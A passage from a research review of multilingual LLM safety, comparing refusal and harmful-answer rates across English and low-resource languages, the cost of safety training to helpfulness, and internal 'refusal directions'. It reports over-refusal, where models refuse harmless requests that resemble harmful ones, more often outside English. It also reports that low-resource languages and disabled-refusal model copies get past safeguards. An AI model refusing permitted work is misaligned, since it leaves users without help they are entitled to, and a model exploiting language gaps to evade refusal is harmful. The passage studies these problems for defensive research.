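| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1 | 15.6 | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.4 | 16.6 | 81.9 | 68.8 |

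The difference between OpenAI models' refusal rates in English and in the African languages fell from 38.5 percentage points in GPT-3.5 to 7.6 in GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 may differ from older models by more than these figures show, because Akinode and colleagues filtered part of the benchmark to remove requests that it easily refused. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost equally often in English and the African languages.

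The improvement is not universal. Gemma 3 refused more often in the African languages than in English, while the newer Gemma 4 refused less often in them than in English. Models from one developer can also differ widely. On direct translations of the 100 standard requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% in English and 58% in Yoruba, while Opus 4.8 did so for 2% in English and 7% in Yoruba.

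It isn't clear from the results why the newer models do better. Their developers may have trained them on refusals in African languages, or the models may have learned the languages better in pretraining and then needed few or no such refusals.

### Errors by judges and translators

Automatic judges are less reliable in the languages where the gaps are largest. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers label 1,500 answers in six African languages. GPT-4.1, their judge, matched the speakers' majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic and 58% in Igbo. Two newer judges raised average agreement only from 65% to 68–70%. A difference of a few points between English and Igbo could therefore come entirely from the judge.

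Government AI safety institutes, led by Singapore's, jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. They mainly wanted to develop a common testing method and compare automatic judges with human ones, and treated the models' scores as secondary.

Translation causes similar problems. If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, answering it is appropriate, but a judge who sees the English original may count the answer as a failure. If the translation is garbled, even a model that refuses reliably may give an irrelevant answer. Human judges and better translations would fix these errors, but adding refusals to the training data would not.

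### What safety training costs in each language

Safety training can make a model less useful even when it doesn't refuse. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured this loss in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared four released models with copies in which other people had disabled refusal. These copies were much like the Llama models that Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained.

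Each released model and its copy without refusals answered 300 harmless requests that looked harmful in each language, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. The *safety cost* is the copy's win rate, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 50 means that the two won equally often, and a value below 50 means that the released model won more often.

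The table compares English with the average of the other five languages. The harmful-answer rates come from MultiJail. The refusal rates come from the 100 harmless requests that most closely resembled harmful ones, and for Qwen3 they appear to come from its reasoning mode. Averages are calculated from the published figures, and all rates are percentages.

| Model | Safety cost: English | Others | Harmful answers: English | Others | Harmless requests refused: English | Others |
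|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 22 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 12 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | 7.9 | 13.1 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 17 | 14 |

Speakers of other languages lost more than English speakers with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. The loss was about equal with Llama 3.3 and smaller outside English with Qwen3, although Yoon and colleagues conclude that speakers of other languages consistently lose more.

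Refusal's effect on helpfulness within a single language is harder to interpret than the differences between languages. The judge preferred the released Gemma 3 to its copy in every language, partly because disabling refusal had also made the copy worse at general tasks. This damage was slightly greater outside English, which should have increased the released model's advantage there, so it can't explain why that advantage was smaller.

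The gaps in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 shrank by about 30% but remained when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. On requests that did not look harmful, Gemma's gap fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so most of the difference was specific to sensitive requests. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese picked the same answer as GPT-5-mini in 88–93% of the cases where neither called a tie. Yoon and colleagues did not run this check for Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

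Refusals explain only part of the loss in helpfulness. On the two easier sets of requests, the released models refused only slightly more often than their copies in most cases. When both answered, the judge's choice depended mostly on which answer was more practical and complete.

### Two models with known training data

Yoon and colleagues also trained two models themselves, so the fine-tuning data is known. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, and trained each model for one pass over 80,000 examples. Both datasets included the same 60,000 ordinary instructions, spread evenly over the six languages. The first model's remaining 20,000 examples were more ordinary instructions in the same languages, while the second model's were English safety examples covering both harmful requests and over-refusal. Safety examples therefore made up 25% of the second model's data, but none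 were in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean or Thai.

The safety cost was 57.9 in English and averaged 41.6 in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues left out Korean because the models often wrote it badly. They interpret the lower average as a sign that the English safety training made the model more cautious mainly in English.

That explanation for the gap is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the score below 50 outside English. If the safety training had failed to carry over, the two models should have been about equally useful in Thai. Instead, the judge preferred the safety-trained model, even though it had seen about 3,300 fewer ordinary examples in each language. The answers in the safety examples may have been better written than those in the ordinary ones, and may have improved the model's writing in every language. Testing both models on harmful requests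 in each language would show more directly whether refusal had carried over.

The released Qwen3 32B's refusals clearly worked outside English. It gave harmful answers to an average of 7.0% of requests in the other languages, compared with 6.7% in English. Its cost, too, was lower outside English, and Yoon and colleagues again suggest that its safety training failed to engage there, but the similar rates of harmful answers are a reason to treat that explanation with caution. Yoon and colleagues also published a second set of costs for this model, apparently from its reasoning mode. These average 41.3 in English and 40.2 in the other five languages, so the gap may largely disappear when the model reasons before it answers.

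### Why the cost is higher outside English in some models

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 probably learned to refuse harmful requests in all six languages, but learned to recognize harmless ones less well outside English. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers at similar rates in English and the other languages, but refused nearly twice as many of the hardest harmless requests outside English. This could happen if most of the harmless training examples that resembled harmful ones were in English. Neuwinger and colleagues saw a milder version in Llama 3.1 8B, where over-refusal rose mainly in languages missing from the training data.

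If so, unnecessary refusals in a language might rise and then fall as developers add safety data. With little or no Thai data, for example, a model may not become more cautious in Thai at all. With more, it may start refusing before it has learned when not to. With enough harmless examples too, unnecessary refusals should become rarer. This could explain why the matched Qwen models and Gemma 3 show different results, but testing it would require training models on several known amounts of Thai data.

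Two results suggest that training data in a language affects a model's safety in that language. Llama 3.3 gave harmful answers to 8.9% of requests in Thai, the only one of the five non-English languages that Meta officially supports for the model, compared with between 12.7% and 16.2% in the other four. In the released Qwen3 32B, the safety cost in Chinese was within two points of the cost in English, while in the matched models it was 16 points lower than in English. Yoon and colleagues, whose own safety data contained no Chinese, attribute this difference to Alibaba's heavy use of Chinese in the released model's alignment training. That is plausible, but the released model is also four times as large as the matched models and was trained very differently.

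## What happens inside the model

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The second failure probably takes less Yoruba data to fix, because the model only has to learn to refuse requests it already detects as harmful. A model that doesn't detect the harm may have to learn much more Yoruba first. Because the answers can look the same in both cases, researchers try to tell the failures apart by measuring activity inside the model as it processes a request.

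### Refusal as a direction

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called *activations*. In Qwen2.5 7B, each list has 3,584 numbers, and researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of change, such as raising some of the numbers and lowering others.

To estimate the direction associated with refusal, researchers give the model many harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at the end of each one, and calculate

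refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

Suppose the model represented each request with only two numbers, and the English averages were (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (4, 0). In Thai, the averages might be (5, 8) and (1, 8). The second number distinguishes the languages, but the direction is the same. If English training teaches the model to refuse whenever the first number is above 3, it will also refuse harmful requests in Thai without any Thai training examples.

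Researchers compare directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, estimated refusal directions in 14 languages and found them nearly parallel. To test whether the direction influences behaviour, they added the English direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and the model stopped answering harmful requests in most other languages. In Yoruba, the share it answered fell from 58% to 28%. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well.

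If the mechanism is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less often in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the *silhouette score*, which is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
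|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

The separation is clearest in English, but it doesn't explain the other differences between languages. Llama separated the two groups better in Yoruba than in German, yet it answered most of the harmful Yoruba requests and very few of the German ones. Wang and colleagues note that the harmful Yoruba requests formed a compact group, which raises the separation score. A compact group can still lie on the wrong side of the boundary between refusing and answering.

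A single refusal direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 directions that produce different kinds of refusal, such as calling a request unethical or treating it as unclear. In a low-resource language, an average over refused requests could mix requests the model treated as harmful with requests it treated as unclear.

### Languages in which models rarely refuse

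Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the measurements in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen2.5 14B.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | not reported | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.17 |
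| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.07 |

Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer where Ivanova compared them. She also measured how much the model's refusals in one language depended on a direction estimated from another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). By her published rates, the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik depended heavily on the English direction (0.81 and 0.89), but English refusals depended very little on the Bashkir direction (0.01) and only partly on the Tajik one (0.30).

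Ivanova's conclusion that directions from poorly aligned languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language is slightly too strong, because refusals in Belarusian depended substantially on the Tajik direction (0.63). The asymmetry may also come partly from the method. Wang and colleagues estimated directions only from harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse. If Ivanova did the same, the Tajik direction would be an average over very few requests and therefore noisy. The Bashkir and Tajik signals also resembled the English one more closely at other layers, so results from a single layer may be misleading.

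In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how far the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language extends along the English refusal direction, as a percentage of the English difference. The result was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language combinations they list, and negative in six of them when the requests were direct translations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

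A low percentage could mean that harmful requests barely change the activations, or that they change them differently than in English. The published figures mostly support the second explanation. In all 12 combinations, the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests was 28% to 60% as large as in English, but in most it was nearly perpendicular to the English direction.

Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand these requests but that this understanding does not trigger refusal. They point to similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 between direct translations and versions adapted to local culture. But both versions are in the same language, and the calculation subtracts the same harmless average from each, so the similarity would probably be high even if the model understood neither very well. Native speakers who read the models' answers found frequent repetition and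 misunderstanding, though Mistral also gave harmful help in fluent Swahili. The evidence is therefore compatible with either a failure to understand the requests or a failure to refuse them once understood, and Oppong and colleagues call it correlational.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) argues more optimistically that developers can recover the English refusal signal in these languages without new training data. It measures the gap between two languages by comparing harmful requests in each, without subtracting the harmless ones. This measure would show a large gap between English and Thai in the two-number example above, even though the refusal direction is the same in both.

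### Recognising harm and acting on it

The disagreement is partly about names. Wang and colleagues call the difference between harmful and harmless requests a refusal direction, while *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) calls essentially the same calculation a harmfulness direction. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters because a model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

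Aziz and colleagues tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. They also scored each request by how far its activations lay along a direction estimated from ten high-resource languages. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. This was true even in many languages where the model usually failed to refuse harmful requests.

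Harmful requests still ranked above harmless ones, but their scores were lower than in high-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above 6. If harmful and harmless requests average 10 and 2 in English but 5 and −1 in Swahili, the model can separate the two kinds well in Swahili and still answer nearly all requests in that language. It would need a lower threshold for Swahili, which might take very few examples to find.

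If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with the same spread, and a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one 99% of the time, the best possible threshold misclassifies 5% of requests. A threshold halfway between one harmful and one harmless example would typically misclassify about 9%, and one based on 32 examples of each would come very close to 5%.

Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each kind often improved a classifier built on these scores. They then used a version of the classifier to strengthen the harm signal when a request seemed harmful and weaken it when it didn't. The table shows the percentage-point gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, averaged over six low-resource languages.

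| Model | Original | No target examples | 32 harmful and 32 harmless target examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Gemma and Qwen gained most of the benefit with no target examples, while Llama needed them. This method adjusts the model as it runs without changing its weights, so fine-tuning may need a different number of examples. A better threshold didn't always lead to a refusal. In about two thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier detected the harm and strengthened the signal, but the model still didn't refuse.

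Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar split in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one. In the middle of the network, the harm directions in English and five Indian languages had cosine similarities of about 0.9, but the harm signal was at least 1.5 times as strong in English as in the other languages. When they strengthened this signal throughout the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random change of the same size made the model refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

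Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised subnetworks, known as *experts*. The experts most associated with harmful requests overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last one. This might explain why the model can recognise harm in every language but refuse in only some, although Kompella and Mahajan did not test whether the lack of overlap causes the failures to refuse.

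### Requests that only look harmful

Aziz and colleagues used harmless requests that were easy to tell from the harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that using such requests makes recognition look better than it is. They trained classifiers on English activations and tested them in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless instructions and then with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

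The table shows how often a harmful request outranked a harmless one in Qwen2.5 7B. The last column gives the lowest error rate any threshold could achieve on the similar requests, again under the bell-curve assumption.

| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Similar harmless requests | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 99.7% | 3% |
| French | 100.0% | 99.3% | 4% |
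| Hindi | 100.0% | 93.1% | 15% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% | 28% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% | 29% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% | 46% |

In Amharic, the classifier did little better than guessing when the requests were worded similarly. Moving the threshold could not fix this, however many examples were used to set it. The model would need to distinguish the requests better, or the classifier would need to use information that it didn't learn to use from the English examples.

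Poor translation could explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. Vietnamese, Arabic and Telugu scored about the same for translation quality, yet performance fell by 2 points in Vietnamese, 4 in Arabic and 21 in Telugu. Words in low-resource languages also tend to break into more tokens. When Balani and Panda also accounted for this, the link between a language's resources and the drop was no longer statistically significant, though nine languages are too few to separate the two causes. The harmful requests in the two tests also came from different collections, so the harmless requests may not be responsible for the whole change.

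These results suggest a way to reconcile the findings of Wang and colleagues with those of Oppong and colleagues. Models may use much the same refusal mechanism in every language, but a harmful request in Twi or Hausa may not produce the signal that triggers it. In support of this, adding the English direction produced many more refusals even in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. The signal could be missing because the model doesn't detect the harm, or because it represents the harm in a form that the refusal mechanism doesn't use. Ifebi and colleagues classify failures by language and layer, and allow for either problem or a mixture of the two.

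Two studies of Qwen2.5 show why it's hard to choose between these explanations. Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English refusal signal when the model processed Swahili, but Balani and Panda's English classifier recognised obvious harm in Swahili almost perfectly. The studies used different requests and layers, and Oppong and colleagues measured a single direction, whereas the classifier could use any combination of thousands of activations. The classifier may also have relied on information that the model doesn't use.

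### Training the shared pathways

*Who Bridges Safety?* looks for the parts of a model that carry refusal across languages. It identifies neurons (single activations within a layer) that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers. It then links neurons in neighbouring layers that are active together or influence each other, forming *safety pathways*. Some of these pathways appear in both English and another language.

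The shared pathways affect refusal. Disrupting them in Llama 3.1 8B raised attack success in other languages from 31% to 53% on AdvBench-x, while disrupting the same number of random pathways left it at 31%. Languages with more shared pathways were also safer, but this correlation is weaker evidence because more pretraining text in a language could lead to both more shared pathways and more reliable refusal.

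The study also offers a formula for how one training step on English and target-language refusals affects refusal in the target language. Adding up the steps over a whole run, and assuming that the effect of each example stays constant, gives

improvement in the target language ≈ η · ( n·|g_T|² + m·(g_S · g_T) ).

Here n and m are the numbers of target and source examples, and η is the learning rate. The vectors g_T and g_S are the changes that an average target example and an average source example make to the weights in the shared pathways, before scaling by η. The product g_S · g_T is positive if the two kinds of example change these weights in similar directions and negative if they change them in opposing directions.

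The share of target examples, rather than their count, therefore matters only if this product is negative. If it is positive, enough source examples may make target examples unnecessary. Suppose the product is negative and each English example undoes 1% of what a Thai example teaches. The Thai examples must then number more than 1% of the English ones, so more than 50 for 5,000 English examples and more than 1,000 for 100,000.

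English refusals probably help Thai refusals, while ordinary English conversations may work against them. The same reasoning could explain why past-tense refusals became less effective when ordinary conversations diluted them to 2% of the data. *Who Bridges Safety?* found that shared neurons responded similarly to harmful requests in English and the other languages. This suggests that the product is positive for refusals, but the paper did not measure the weight changes.

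The researchers then trained only the weights in the English safety pathways, which make up less than 1% of the model. Adding translated refusals to the English ones lowered Qwen3 8B's attack success rate on MultiJail from 23.4% to 8.3%, and Gemma 2 9B's from 3.9% to 2.3%. They describe the translations as a linguistic anchor that helps English safety training carry over to other languages. They did not vary the amount of translated text, so the results don't show how little would be enough.

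In a separate test, Gemma was trained on all but one of the languages, with a different language left out each time. Average attack success on MultiJail in the left-out language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The paper suggests that languages with less pretraining text, such as Nepali, may depend more on their own examples. Yet attack success in Nepali fell from 13.7% to 2.9% without any Nepali examples, a larger drop than in Bengali (13.0% to 7.3%).

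The choice of which pathways to train mattered more for Qwen3 than for Llama. In Llama, training the safety pathways lowered the attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 5.0%, and training random pathways of the same size lowered it to 9.0%. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the training data and not from choosing the right weights. In Qwen3, the rate was 8.3% after training the safety pathways and 26.9% after training random ones.

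### When shared circuits spread refusal too far

When two tasks share a circuit, refusal can spread to requests the model should answer. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) studies this in tiny two-layer models that copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Four solved examples show the model which task to do.

Bruijns and colleagues pretrained some models on an equal mixture of two tasks throughout. They started others on 90% of one task and gradually moved to an equal mixture. They then fine-tuned each model to refuse one task and keep doing the other, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. The models with balanced pretraining also refused many requests for the task they were meant to keep doing, especially early in fine-tuning, while those whose pretraining was initially unbalanced rarely did.

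The cause appears to be how the models organised the tasks. Disabling attention in the second layer of the balanced models cut accuracy to about 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In the unbalanced models, it cut accuracy to 2% on one task but left it at 99% on the other. Transferring activations between runs confirmed that the balanced models used one main circuit for both tasks, while the unbalanced models used largely separate ones. Because Bruijns and colleagues controlled the pretraining, this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of existing languages. Only 22 of the 100 balanced models learned both tasks well enough to include, though, and they may not be typical.

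This kind of spillover is useful between languages. If a model handles English and Thai requests with the same circuit, English refusals should carry over to Thai without any Thai examples. But developers don't want refusals to carry over from harmful requests to harmless ones that resemble them. Pretraining that separates tasks more cleanly might reduce over-refusal but also make refusal harder to transfer between languages. Bruijns and colleagues don't know whether the effect occurs in large models. English also usually dominates a large model's pretraining from start to finish, so the experiment doesn't show how much Thai text pretraining should include.

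### Predictions for the target count

The table shows how many target examples a model should need, depending on what it can already do in the target language. The estimates of tens of examples come from the threshold calculation, and no one has tested them by fine-tuning.

| What the model can already do | Target examples needed | Internal sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise harm and refuse | None | Harmful requests score above the threshold |
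| Recognise harm, but too weakly to refuse | Tens | Requests rank correctly, but scores are low |
| Recognise only obvious harm | Tens for obvious requests, many more for similar ones | Ranking gets worse when harmless requests look harmful |
| Understand very little of the request | More text in the language, not just more refusals | Ranking is close to chance even for obvious harm |

Some of the earlier results fit these predictions. Olmo's over-refusal in Swahili rose, as one would expect if it recognised only obvious harm. Qwen3 8B's unusable Swahili answers after self-distillation suggest that it needed more Swahili text.

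After Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama in 44 languages, it refused equally well in 16 others. Kompella and Mahajan's findings suggest a different result, because if the last stage of refusal is specific to each language, every language should need some examples of its own. Llama may have learned that stage earlier, during Meta's safety training, or the final layers may matter less than the lack of overlap between languages suggests.

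Most comparisons between languages can't show what adding refusal examples to the training data would do. Languages with more pretraining text tend to have clearer harm signals and more reliable refusal, and developers probably include more safety examples in them. Any of these differences could produce the correlation between clear signals and refusal. Adding a direction to the model's activations shows that the direction can cause refusal, but not that a few fine-tuning examples would have the same effect.

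A dose-response experiment on refusal would also test this if researchers measured the model's activations at each number of target examples. If the examples mainly move the threshold for refusing, the model should refuse more often but be no better at ranking harmful requests above similar harmless ones. If they improve recognition, the ranking should improve too.
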